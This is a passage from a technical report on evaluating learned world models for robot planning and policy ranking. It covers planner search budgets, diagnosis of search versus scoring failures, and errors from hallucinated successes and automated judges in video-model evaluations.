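Giving every model the same planner settings can also be unfair. Terver and colleagues normally let the predictor see the last two frames while planning, but predictions got rapidly worse when the planner supplied more frames than the model had trained with, so they used one frame for models trained on one. NeverGrad did about as well as CEM on their robot manipulation data without any tuning, so using it leaves developers fewer settings to tune harder for a favoured model.

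### When a learned policy proposes the actions

INTACT, another model that Li and colleagues tested, comes with an actor, a network that proposes an action directly from the current and goal images. CEM then refines the proposal. On 100 development episodes of Push-T they tried the parts separately:

| Planner | Sequences per plan | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | 0 | 83 |
| Actor with a short search | 384 | 88 |
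| CEM without the actor | 9,000 | 92 |
| Actor with CEM | 2,400 | 96 |
| Actor with CEM | 9,000 | 96 |

INTACT achieves most of its 96% without any search. If a benchmark compared it with a model that has no actor, the actor's contribution would look like an advantage of the world model.

More search can even hurt such a system. On Reacher, INTACT succeeded in 85 of 100 new episodes with the full search and in all 100 of the same episodes with a smaller search of 300 sequences, a difference far larger than chance would explain. A plausible reason is that a long search moves away from the actor's good proposals towards sequences that the model overrates, though Li and colleagues don't test this. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) reports a similar result on Push-T, where gradient descent reached a much lower predicted cost than a learned proposer that stays close to recorded behaviour, but didn't succeed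 more often.

MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board and video games, is a clear example of the issue. It learns a model of rewards and values, and plans by tree search. Each *simulation* adds one action to the tree, and a learned policy suggests which actions to try. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced MuZero, tested trained networks with different numbers of simulations. In Ms. Pacman, playing with search was clearly better than following the policy alone.

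*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examined where the benefit of planning comes from. It tested variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go, Atari games and simulated robots, with scores scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100. A variant that only looked one step ahead had a median score of 46.7. A variant that searched during training but not at test time had a median of 90.3, so test-time search added only about 10 points. In a separate test that excluded Go, the gain was 7.4 points. Raising the search from between 10 and 50 simulations to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points. The exceptions were Acrobot and Go, where test-time search helped a lot.

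The small gain doesn't show that MuZero's model is poor, because its policy is trained to imitate the search results and by the end of training has already learned most of what search can find. A goal-image planner like DINO-WM has no such policy and relies entirely on search, so trying 9,000 action sequences instead of 320 can add 55 points on Push-T.

Hamrick and colleagues also swapped the learned model for the true simulator, which raised scores by a median of only about 2 points over the usual setting. They then replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action whether or not the policy recommends it. Scores collapsed, even with the true simulator, because the learned values were wrong for actions that the policy rarely takes. A tester who saw only this result might wrongly blame the dynamics model.

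A good policy can also mask a model's errors. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compared planning guided by the learned policy with planning that treated all actions as equally promising. Removing the policy's guidance reduced performance more with the learned model than with the true model, except in the Atari game Breakout. This would be expected if the policy keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is accurate.

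### A protocol for comparing models

A tester can't remove the planner from a planning test, but can show how much of the result depends on it:

1. Tune each model's planner on tasks that the final comparison leaves out, with the same number of trials for each model. Then freeze the settings.
2. Run every model on the same test episodes at several search budgets, from a single CEM round to beyond the usual default.
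3. At each budget, run the planner both with replanning and with one plan executed to the end. Add a single plan that scores as many sequences as the replanning robot scores in a whole episode.
4. Vary the planning horizon as well, and state at which step the planner scores its candidates.
5. If a learned policy proposes actions, run it alone, and run the search without it.
6. Execute one fixed pool of candidates from each start state, let every model rank the same pool, and report the normalised regret with its interval.

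The claim being tested determines whether to tune on other tasks or on spare episodes of the same task. The budgets that Li and colleagues accepted vary so much between tasks that settings tuned on one task may work poorly on another. A user with a new task will face that loss too, so an evaluation that supports a claim about new tasks should include it. For a claim about Push-T alone, tuning on separate Push-T episodes is enough.

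The sweep needn't cover every combination. Five budgets, three horizons and two replanning schedules make 30 settings, or 4,320 runs per model at 144 episodes each. Varying one setting at a time would take fewer runs, but it would miss that replanning added 24 points on Push-T with the small search and almost nothing with the large one. Crossing budget with replanning and trying the two other horizons only at the default budget takes 12 settings, or 1,728 runs. The single plan with matched search adds to that total.

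The tester should plot success against search budget, with one curve per model and an interval around each. If one model's curve lies above the other's throughout, the ranking doesn't depend on the budget. If the curves cross, there is no single ranking, and the tester should say which model is better at the budget a robot can run. A curve that is high from the start suggests that a learned policy or an easy task accounts for most of the success, and one that falls as the search grows suggests model exploitation. The tester has to fix the budget for any main comparison before the test, because choosing the point where a favoured model leads brings back the bias of picking the best-looking result.

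It helps to report the planning budget in both sequences and seconds. Li and colleagues cut planning time with Fast-LeWM from 11.5 to 4.7 seconds per plan just by encoding the current and goal images once instead of in every round, which changed none of the chosen actions. In a comparison at equal planning time, this speedup would have looked like an improvement in the model.

The ranking test needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, or a physical setup with carefully matched starting states and far fewer candidates. The candidate pool should mix recorded sequences with final candidates from each model's own search, because a model may rank ordinary pushes well but misrank the ones its planner finds. The true cost should be the one the success test uses. Otherwise, a model may improve at something the task doesn't reward, as happened with Zhang and Li's replacement cost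 on PointMaze.

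## Finding out why a plan failed

When a planner fails, its log usually contains little more than the plan it chose and that plan's predicted cost. Developers tend to respond by adding more search or improving the model, but these fix different faults. Jia and colleagues give a procedure for telling the faults apart, which requires tasks with a *known solution*, an action sequence that someone has already seen succeed.

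On Push-T they make such tasks from recordings. They take 30 steps of a demonstration, reset the simulator to the state where those steps begin, replay the actions and use the final image as the goal. After the planner has failed on the task, the tester takes three measurements:

1. Execute the candidates that the planner scored, from the same start state, and check whether any of them succeeds.
2. Roll the known solution through the world model and compute its planning cost, as if it were one more candidate.
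3. Encode the images that the executed plans led to, and compare the cost of these real outcomes with the cost of the predicted ones.

If the known solution has a lower cost than every candidate the planner tried, the failure is a *search failure*, because the planner would have picked that solution if it had sampled it. If some candidate has the same or a lower cost, it is a *scoring failure*, because the cost function rates another plan at least as good as one that works. Machine translation researchers use a similar test, scoring a reference translation to see whether the search missed it.

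On a Push-T task, for example, the best recorded candidate had a predicted cost of 0.33 and the known solution had 0.091, so the search had missed a much better plan. On a door-opening task in Metaworld, by contrast, the planner's choice had a lower predicted cost (0.79) than the known solution (1.00). The model predicted that the chosen plan would open the door, but the door stopped half open. The real cost was 1.67 for the chosen plan and zero for the known solution.

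Jia and colleagues first ran the procedure on 64 Push-T tasks with DINO-WM. A plan succeeded only if the pusher and the block both ended near their targets. For each task they executed 900 of the 9,000 candidates that CEM had scored, taken from rounds 1, 15 and 30. The candidate with the lowest cost succeeded on 44 tasks, and at least one candidate succeeded on 47. Perfect choice among the 900 would therefore have prevented only 3 of the 20 failures. In the other 17, the known solution had a lower cost than any of the 900 candidates.

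### What each label leaves open

Labeling a failure as a search failure doesn't guarantee that a larger search will find a working plan, since CEM may need far more samples than a robot has time for. The label also doesn't show that the cost ranks the other plans correctly. The known solution ends exactly at the goal image, so an accurate model gives it a cost near zero even if latent distance is a poor guide elsewhere. For example, latent distance might shrink as a robot drives into a dead end. With a perfect predictor, the known solution has zero cost and every candidate has a higher cost, so this counts as a search failure by definition, even though the cost led the search into the dead end.

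A scoring label doesn't rule out that the search also missed good plans. It does prove a prediction error of a certain size. Let ε(a) again be the real cost of plan a minus its predicted cost, and ā the known solution, whose real cost is zero. If a candidate a costs no more than ā in the model, then

C_real(a) − ε(a) ≤ −ε(ā), and therefore ε(a) − ε(ā) ≥ C_real(a).

In the door example, the left side is 0.88 + 1.00 = 1.88, and the real cost is 1.67. When a failed plan has a large real cost, as here, the prediction must be badly wrong. When a failed plan has a real cost near zero, a tiny prediction error is enough for the scoring label, and the main fault is that latent distance doesn't distinguish failure from success. The third measurement separates these two cases.

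Labels also depend on which candidates and which solution are compared. On the 64 tasks above, an unrecorded candidate could have had a lower cost than the known solution. Jia and colleagues recorded all 9,000 candidates on a separate set of Push-T episodes, and comparing the known solution with all of them gave every failure the same label as comparing it with only the final round. On Metaworld, replacing the known solution with other successful plans would have changed one of 50 labels.

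Scoring the known solution takes one rollout in the model and no robot time. Executing the candidates for the 64 tasks, with two versions of CEM, took 115,200 simulated runs. On a physical robot, a tester can therefore score the known solution for every failure and execute only a few candidates. The robot has to start close to where the demonstration started, or the known solution may no longer work.

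### Search failures on Push-T, scoring failures on Metaworld

The main tests covered four simulated environments:

| Environment | World model | Failures of CEM | Of these, search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

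The usual Metaworld protocol places the goal 100 steps ahead, but the planner looks only 30 steps ahead. No 30-step plan can reach such a goal, so comparing plans with a known solution would not be useful. Jia and colleagues instead cut 112 short tasks from expert runs, choosing the 30 steps in which the object moved most.

The cost itself worked well on Metaworld when applied to real outcomes. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn success has a lower cost than a randomly drawn failure, was 0.94 for real outcomes and 0.54 for predicted ones, where 0.5 is guessing. Within a single task, the cost ranked the successful plan ahead of the failed one in 98% of pairs on real outcomes and 25% on predicted ones. A figure below 50% is expected here because the pairs include plans that CEM selected for their low predicted cost.

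CEM solved fewer of the 28 development tasks when Jia and colleagues cut its search from 4,500 candidates to 450, which suggests that it had not been failing because it searched too hard and found the model's flaws. Even with the smaller search, none of its failures was a search failure.

A failure label from one model or goal distance may not hold for another, even in the same environment. When the researchers moved the Push-T goal twice as far away, scoring failures with DINO-WM rose from 3 of 20 to 13 of 25, while 18 of JEPA-WM's 19 failures were still search failures.

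### When a larger search helps

Jia and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple error model. Suppose the planner picks from N fixed candidates, and the errors ε average zero, are sub-Gaussian with spread σ and don't depend on the real costs. Let â be the candidate with the lowest predicted cost and a* the one with the lowest real cost. As shown at the start of the report, the regret is at most ε(â) − ε(a*). The error on a* averages zero, and the error on â is at most the largest of N errors, so on average

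C_real(â) − C_real(a*) ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

Their Proposition 1 has a factor of 2 that these assumptions don't require. By the same proposition, the predicted cost of the chosen plan is on average no higher than the best real cost, which is another example of the optimizer's curse.

For 9,000 candidates, √(2 ln N) is about 4.3. If σ is 0.01, the chosen plan's real cost is on average within 0.043 of the best. If working plans have real costs below 0.05 and failing ones above 0.3, the planner will nearly always pick a working plan when it has sampled one, so a failure means the search didn't sample one. If σ is 0.3, the average gap can be as large as 1.3, and the planner can easily choose a failing plan over a working one. Adding candidates then mostly gives it more chances to find a large error.

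CEM's candidates aren't fixed, so this prediction needs testing. The researchers quadrupled the number of samples per round and recorded how the predicted and real costs of CEM's best candidate changed on each task. They predicted beforehand that the two changes would have a rank correlation above 0.2 on Push-T and below 0.2 on Metaworld.

| | Rank correlation of the changes | Successes, normal search | Successes, four times larger |
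|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 0.51 | 62 of 96 | 70 |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 0.24 | 68 of 96 | 70 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | −0.10 | 45 of 112 | 43 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | −0.02 | 27 of 112 | 34 |

On Metaworld, the larger search found a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks with each model. With DINO-WM, the median predicted cost fell from 0.317 to 0.308, while the median real cost rose from 0.628 to 0.667. On Push-T, the median real cost fell from 0.170 to 0.126. The evidence is weaker for JEPA-WM. Its correlations differ in the predicted direction, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.61, and its seven extra successes on Metaworld exceed the three the researchers had allowed for.

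### Averaging demonstrations without the model

If a search has missed good plans, adding recorded ones should help. If the model's scores are wrong, adding plans for the model to score should do little. Jia and colleagues tested this with 30-step pieces of demonstrations, called *windows*. For each task they retrieved the windows that best matched the robot's current position and its position at the goal, and used them in three ways:

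- *Expand*, which appeared in the comparison of searches earlier, adds 100 windows to CEM's final candidates and picks the plan with the lowest cost.
- The *warm start* puts the windows among the samples in CEM's first round.
- *Average* executes the mean of the 30 nearest windows and doesn't use the world model at all.

On Push-T, Expand raised the number of successful episodes out of 96 from 62 to 78 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM. It turned 30 search failures into successes but none of the 10 scoring failures. On Metaworld, Expand picked a window in only one of 112 tasks with DINO-WM and in none with JEPA-WM.

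Average solved 127 of 168 newly generated Metaworld tasks, four from each of 42 families. Letting the world model choose one of the same 30 windows solved 84 tasks with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM. CEM with a warm start from those windows solved 92 and 89, respectively.

At least one of the same 30 windows succeeded in 95% of tasks. Choosing among them by the latent distance of their real outcomes succeeded in 80%, choosing by DINO-WM's predictions in 50%, and choosing at random in 45%. Relying on latent distance therefore lowered success by about 15 points, and using predictions instead of real outcomes lowered it by another 30.

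Averaging works when the windows scatter around a good plan. If their end positions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 6 cm, the mean of 30 is off by about 6/√30 ≈ 1.1 cm. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the windows share, and it fails when timing or path matters. On Wall, demonstrations pass through the door at different moments, and Average solved 3 of 64 tasks, compared with 59 for the warm start.

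The Metaworld result should be discounted somewhat as evidence for Average as a planning method. The retrieval uses the hand's goal position, and without that position Average solved 13 tasks instead of 127. Most of its lead over the warm start came from placing the hand, and its lead in placing the object could be chance. A policy trained on the demonstrations did as well as Average. Average's advantage over the model's choice is better supported, because Average also placed the object correctly more often when both methods used the same 30 windows.

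### Making the model worse on purpose

The environments differ in many ways besides the accuracy of their models. To isolate the effect of accuracy, Jia and colleagues kept Push-T, its tasks and the planner fixed and quantized the predictor, storing it with fewer bits per number. They identified the type of failure on 32 development tasks, then counted successes on 96 new episodes. Average solved 53 of the 96 at every precision because it doesn't use the model.

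| Precision | DINO-WM: scoring failures | DINO-WM: warm start solves | JEPA-WM: scoring failures | JEPA-WM: warm start solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 86 | 33% | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 0% | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 38% | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 73% | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Lower precision turned search failures into scoring failures and made Average the better choice, but the second change came later. With DINO-WM at 6 bits, most failures were already scoring failures, but the warm start still did as well as Average because it also solves the many tasks that CEM solves anyway. The percentages are also based on few cases, such as the six JEPA-WM failures at full precision.

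The researchers therefore used a rule that accounts for how often CEM fails. It picks the warm start if the share of all tasks that CEM fails because of scoring is smaller than the share that Average fails. Over the ten settings, using the rule solved 678 of 960 episodes, against 530 for always using Average and 517 for always using the warm start. But running both methods on the development tasks and keeping the better one led to the same choices.

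The labels also helped predict which method would repair an individual failure. In 188 cases exactly one of the two methods worked, and the label identified the right one in 151, compared with about 136 for randomly shuffled labels. The advantage over shuffled labels was clear for DINO-WM but could be chance for JEPA-WM.

### Prediction error or a misleading distance

Min and colleagues made the third measurement on LeWorldModel. At each of 64 start states per task, they executed 300 candidates, ranked them by latent distance to the goal, and compared the ranking with the physical error. On Reacher, the rank correlation rose from 0.46 with predicted outcomes to 0.98 with real ones, so the predictor caused nearly all of the loss. On Push-T, it rose only from 0.19 to 0.63, so the distance itself also caused a substantial loss.

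On Cube, where a robot moves a block, both correlations were near zero for all five model families tested. Neither a better predictor nor a larger search can improve planning there with the same cost function.

According to Jia and colleagues, a 2026 workshop paper by Haoran Li likewise splits the loss in decision quality into parts due to prediction, latent distance and search, and finds that which part is largest depends on the setting. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) describes another split by Wu and colleagues, who measure the predictor's reach and capacity separately from hallucination by the planner. These measures tracked planning success far better than common checks on the latent space.

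Replacing the predictor with the simulator, as *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* does, rules out prediction error as the cause of any remaining failures. *IMWM* (2026) did this with the encoder, cost and search budget unchanged, and planning barely improved. The paper attributes the remaining failures to search, but the swap alone can't establish that, because the latent cost guiding the search could also be at fault.

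A tester can check latent distance without a planner by encoding images from known positions and plotting latent distance against true distance. Singh did this on TwoRoom and found that latent distance levels off as true distance grows. Even in the band from 20 to 40 units, its correlation with true distance was only 0.18. The fault also showed in planning, where 26 of the 37 failed runs on distant goals ended further from the goal than they started.

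Singh first switched to a cost based on decoded positions, which raised success on these goals to 88%. Singh then trained a small network to predict how many frames apart two recorded images were, a distance that reflects the detour through the door. Planning with this estimate as the cost reached 98%. At equal straight-line distance, the network's cost was 24% higher for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for pairs in the same room, whereas the original latent cost was 4% lower for pairs on opposite sides.

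On the originally released model, the new cost reached only 34%, compared with 70% for decoded positions. The network had learned from real images, but a planner feeds it predicted latents, which raised its average error from 10 frames to 18. Training it on predicted latents as well reduced the error to 8 frames. The 34% was measured after this correction, so a tester has to run a learned cost in closed loop on each model before relying on it.

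### Errors that a low prediction loss hides

If a tester suspects the predictor, they can look for its errors without running a planner. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept the start state and observed future of a recorded transition fixed and searched for a nearby action with a lower prediction error than the recorded one. They then executed both actions from the same simulator state. In four environments, the alternative actions ended further from the recorded outcome than the recorded actions did, despite their lower prediction error. If that outcome were the goal, a planner would choose the worse action.

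Their remedy adds a training penalty whenever such alternatives have a lower average error than the recorded actions in a batch. Planning success rose in every comparison, though often only slightly. With LeWorldModel on Push-T, it rose from 81.0% to 83.2%. The largest gain, from 82.0% to 95.8%, came with another model on a harder version of TwoRoom. Each figure averages five planner seeds on one trained checkpoint, so the small gains could come from variation between training runs.

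A predictor can also respond to actions by the right amount but in the wrong direction. Min and colleagues compared how the predicted and real outcomes change when the action sequence changes. On TwoRoom, DINO-WM's predicted changes were 1.05 times the true size, but their cosine similarity with the true changes was only 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. Checking that predictions depend on the action would not reveal this. *ATM* (2026) tests whether one can recover the action from the change between two latents, and whether this works the same way for real and predicted changes. Across three tasks, how well one could recover the action from real changes tracked planning success much better than prediction loss did.

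Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, tested whether a predictor keeps information that matters for safety. Their world model drives a car in the CARLA simulator. They trained a small classifier, or *probe*, to detect an obstacle from latent states that include the current camera image. They then applied it to states that the model had imagined without new images:

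| Latent state | AUROC of the obstacle probe |
|---|---|
| With the current image | 0.85 |
| After 1 imagined step | 0.79 |
| After 5 | 0.77 |
| After 10 | 0.74 |
| After 15 | 0.71 |

Without obstacle coordinates from the simulator, the car avoided no obstacles. Disagreement between the model's five prediction heads detected obstacles barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52), so penalizing disagreement would not have steered the planner away from obstacles.

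The study used a single trained model. The probe had learned only from states with images, so part of the decline may come from applying it to a different kind of input. Kwon and colleagues argue that this mismatch would cause one drop at the start rather than a steady decline, but it could also grow with each imagined step. Training a second probe on imagined states would test this. The driving failures may have other causes too, because the test without coordinates removed six obstacle-handling mechanisms at once.

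### From pattern to remedy

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No plan of the planner's length can reach the goal | Goal beyond the horizon | Nearer subgoals or a longer plan |
| The known solution costs less than every candidate, and the cost ranks real outcomes well | Search | More samples, a better sampler, or a warm start from demonstrations |
| The known solution costs less than every candidate, but plans end further from the goal than they began | Latent distance misleads the search | A cost based on decoded positions or on steps to the goal |
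| A failed candidate costs no more than the known solution, and the cost ranks real outcomes well but predicted ones badly | Prediction error | A better predictor, or plans that stay close to demonstrations |
| The cost ranks real outcomes no better than chance | Latent distance | A different cost, before any work on the predictor |
| A probe finds an obstacle in encoded images but not in imagined states | The predictor loses information | Training on longer rollouts, or shorter plans with replanning |

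A plan can fail for several reasons at once, and fixing one may expose another. A tester can repeat the measurements after each change, using tasks that played no part in choosing it. When the candidate remedies are easy to run, such as a warm start or an average of demonstrations, trying each on spare episodes is simpler than diagnosing every failure. Diagnosis is more useful when a remedy requires new robot data or retraining the model, because scoring a few dozen known solutions first can show whether the predictor is the likely cause.

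## Ranking existing policies inside the model

A developer who has several trained robot policies needs to know which one is best, and whether any of them is good enough to use. Finding out on hardware is slow. *GigaWorld-1* gives the example of OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot policy, whose evaluation took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 runs. A world model can stand in for the robot:

1. Choose the policies, which stay fixed throughout the test, and a set of start states and instructions.
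2. Give a policy the instruction and the first camera image. It returns a short sequence of actions.
3. Let the world model generate the images that would follow, and feed them back to the policy as its next observation. Repeat until the episode ends.
4. Have a person or a vision-language model watch the generated video and decide whether the task succeeded.
5. Run the same policies on the robot from matching start states, and compare the predicted success rates with the real ones.

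The predicted rate minus the real one is the return gap.

### Correlation, absolute error and rank violation

Suppose n policies have real success rates R_i with mean m, and predicted rates R̂_i with mean m̂. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs follow a rising straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1:

r = Σ (R_i − m)(R̂_i − m̂) / √(Σ (R_i − m)² · Σ (R̂_i − m̂)²)

The *mean absolute error* is the average of |R̂_i − R_i|. The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, comes from a 2024 paper by Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu and colleagues on testing real-robot policies in simulators. If the model puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation V(i, j) is the difference between their real rates, |R_i − R_j|. Otherwise it is zero. MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages over the policies:

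MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j V(i, j)

Take three policies:

| Policy | Real rate | Predicted rate | Absolute error | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.09/√(0.18 × 0.0867) ≈ 0.72. The MMRV is 0.6/3 = 0.2, and the mean absolute error is also 0.2. The model ranks policies 1 and 2 in the wrong order, but the policy with the highest predicted rate is still the best one.

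A second model that predicts half of every real rate (0.1, 0.25 and 0.4) has a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0, although its mean absolute error is larger, at 0.25. It is better for choosing among the three policies, but its prediction of 0.4 for policy 3 would lead someone to wrongly prefer a trusted controller that succeeds 60% of the time.

An MMRV value is hard to interpret without reference points. With these real rates, a model that predicts the same rate for every policy has an MMRV of 0.3, because a predicted tie counts as a violation for the worse policy. A model that completely reverses the order has an MMRV of 0.5. If all the real rates lie between 0.60 and 0.65, the MMRV can't exceed 0.05, however wrong the order is.

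### Two tests on real robots

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, published by Google DeepMind in December 2025, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see as the robot moved through a given series of poses. They ran eight variants of a Gemini Robotics policy in this model on 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged the generated videos.

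The model ranked the eight variants accurately, and its predicted rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low, so the return gap was negative. The model's known weaknesses include contact and small objects, and in one generated video a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

Choromanski and colleagues then tested whether the model could predict performance in unfamiliar scenes. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle to the first frame. They then recreated these scenes on a real table. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance least and the unfamiliar objects most (MMRV 0.06, correlation 0.86). Across five policies, its predictions were less useful for unfamiliar objects,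 because every policy did badly and there was little difference to rank.

The videos also showed how the policies fail. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana. In a scene built to test safety, the robot had to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. A trial with real props reproduced the contact. Finding failures doesn't require accurate success rates, since a tester can confirm each failure with props. But a policy that behaves safely in the model could still be dangerous in reality.

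The other test is in *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which compared 18 policies, some trained from scratch and some fine-tuned from π0, on tasks with bowls, blocks and a towel. Each policy had 20 real and 50 imagined trials, and the correlation between real and imagined results was 0.88.

Even a perfect model would be unlikely to reach a correlation of 1 in this test, because both success rates are noisy. Suppose the policies' true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 20 real and 50 imagined trials per policy, a model that reproduced every true rate exactly would have an expected correlation of about 0.91. A result of 0.88 may therefore be close to the best achievable in this test.

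### Failed grasps that succeed in the model

Most robot recordings are demonstrations in which a person completes the task. In these recordings, objects rise when the gripper closes and lifts, so a model trained on them may predict that an object rises even when the gripper has missed it. Yin and colleagues found that these hallucinated successes were the most common failure of models trained on human data.

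Their remedy is to let the robot play. A vision-language model looks at the table and proposes a small task, and a general-purpose policy attempts it, often badly. The robot can do this for up to eight hours without supervision, and it produced 30 hours of data. To see what the play data contributed, Yin and colleagues also trained one model on six hours of play and another on six hours of demonstrations. The two had almost the same image error on clips of successful actions (0.082 and 0.084), but the play model had a lower error on missed grasps (0.066 versus 0.080).

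Variety alone doesn't help, though. A third model, trained on data from a person handling the same objects freely, was the worst at predicting success rates. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because the data didn't resemble what policies do.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to fix hallucinated successes without new robot data. They alter the end of a recorded movement so that the grasp may miss, and generate a video of the result. No real video exists for comparison, but some errors are visible without it, such as a cup that rises beside an empty gripper. A second network, trained on human labels of such defects, scores the videos, and they train the world model on the scores. On 160 altered movements, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

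To test the result as a judge of policies, Li and colleagues ran four policies on three two-armed tasks in the simulator RoboTwin 2.0, with two visual settings and ten layouts of each. The simulator's outcomes served as ground truth. They compared DreamTrue with another model, Ctrl-World:

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of the 24 success rates | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
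| Average predicted minus real rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Failures that became successes, of 144 | 26 | 12 |
| Successes that became failures, of 96 | 13 | 11 |
| Correlation | 0.86 | 0.96 |

DreamTrue got 23 of the 240 episodes wrong, but its average gap is nearly zero because 12 errors in one direction cancel 11 in the other. The table doesn't show how much the training on altered movements contributed, because it has no column for DreamTrue before that training. DreamTrue had also trained on recordings from RoboTwin, which may have helped.

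Each policy acted in the simulator, and the world model then received the complete list of recorded actions, so this wasn't a closed-loop test either. In closed loop, the policy would respond to the generated images. If it sees the cup rise, it will carry on as if it were holding the cup, and if the cup looks distorted, it may do something it would never do in reality. Replaying actions tests whether the model predicts their outcome, which is an easier task.

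Hallucinated successes don't necessarily spoil a ranking. If a share t of a policy's successes and a share f of its failures look like successes in the model, the predicted rate is

R̂ = t·R + f·(1 − R).

When t and f are the same for every policy and t is larger than f, a higher real success rate always gives a higher predicted one. The order can change when t or f differs between policies. Suppose policy A succeeds 50% of the time and fails by knocking the object over, which the model usually predicts correctly (f = 0.05). Policy B succeeds 40% of the time and fails by narrowly missing the grasp (f = 0.3). With t = 0.9 for both, the model predicts a success rate of 47.5% for A and 54% for B.

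The shares seem to vary in practice. If they had been constant in the RoboTwin test, a line fitted to Ctrl-World's predicted rates would have had a slope of about 0.68 (83/96 − 26/144), but Li and colleagues report a slope of 0.92. For DreamTrue, constant shares would have given a slope of 0.80, and the reported slope is 1.03.

### Sampling steps, actions and long episodes

Most video models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in a number of *sampling steps*. Taking fewer steps saves computation, which matters when a test needs thousands of videos. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) measured how this affects policy evaluation. They ran three policies on 17 tasks in several video models, with a vision-language model as the judge. For a model built in the standard way, the correlation between judged and real success across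 policies and tasks fell from 0.51 with ten steps to 0.21 with two.

Scardecchia and Yang also trained latents to be easy to predict from the previous latent and the action, and the model that used them avoided the drop, with correlations of 0.62 with ten steps and 0.67 with two. Two of their other models both had correlations of 0.57 with ten steps, but with two steps one had 0.51 and the other 0.21. These figures have standard errors of 0.07 to 0.10 and come from one training run per model.

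A setting that uses less compute can also reverse the order of two policies if it degrades one policy's videos more than the other's. Suppose one policy picks up a cup by its thin handle and succeeds 70% of the time, and another grips the rim and succeeds 60% of the time. If the handle dissolves in videos generated with only two steps, the model may predict 30% for the first policy and 45% for the second. A tester can fix the settings in advance, repeat part of the ranking with more steps, and test any pair whose order changes on the real robot.

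How a model receives actions also matters, because a model that ignores them will give every policy much the same score. *GigaWorld-1* compared several ways of feeding robot movements into the same small video model and measured how closely the generated arm followed the intended path. Supplying the actions as separate tokens for the model to attend to scored 0.162, hardly better than giving it no actions (0.158). Drawing the planned movement as an image aligned with the video frames raised the score to 0.353.

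Errors also accumulate over an episode. *GigaWorld-1* measured how closely generated video matched the real video over 40 seconds, using a pixel-based score where higher is better. The generator SVD's score fell from 14.1 in the first eight seconds to 6.9 in the last eight. The score of a model that kept a memory of the first frame and earlier motion fell only from 19.8 to 17.4. A good ranking over eight-second episodes, like the one from the Veo model, may therefore not hold for a task that takes a minute.

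### Errors by the judge

In *GigaWorld-1*'s benchmark, WMBench, policies act inside world models on eight manipulation tasks, and people compare each complete episode with the real one. They score it from 0 to 3:

| Score | Outcome matches the real episode | Video quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Good |
| 2 | Yes | Flawed |
| 1 | No | Good |
| 0 | No | Very poor |

The share of episodes that score 2 or 3 is more informative than the average score, which doesn't show how often the model gets the outcome right. A model that always predicts the wrong outcome in a clean video averages 1, and so does one that is right half the time but produces ugly videos. The scale also gives points for visual quality, which partly explains the strong correlation (0.78) that *GigaWorld-1* finds between this score and automatic measures of visual fidelity. Measures of background stability correlated negatively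 with the score (−0.45), because a frozen video does well on them.

The paper describes a world model based on its findings, also called GigaWorld-1, and reports that the model beats strong baselines by 14.9% on the benchmark's core measure of alignment. This is a relative gain in a score, so it doesn't show how many more outcomes the model predicts correctly.

Human scoring is expensive, so the paper also trained a vision-language model to do it. On more than 5,000 videos, the model gave the same score as people 87.8% of the time and came within one level 99.2% of the time. However, a one-level error can still confuse a wrong outcome with a right one, because the dividing line falls between scores of 1 and 2.

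Errors by the judge affect predicted rates in the same way as hallucinated successes, and a tester who sees only the final rates can't tell the two apart. The tester can check for these errors by having the same judge score videos of the real runs, whose outcomes are known, and counting its mistakes separately for each policy. A judge that accepts near misses will accept them in real videos too. It also helps to hide from the judge which policy and world model produced each video. Li and colleagues did this in the RoboTwin test, showed each person the videos in a different random order, and took the majority vote.

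### Few policies and several tasks

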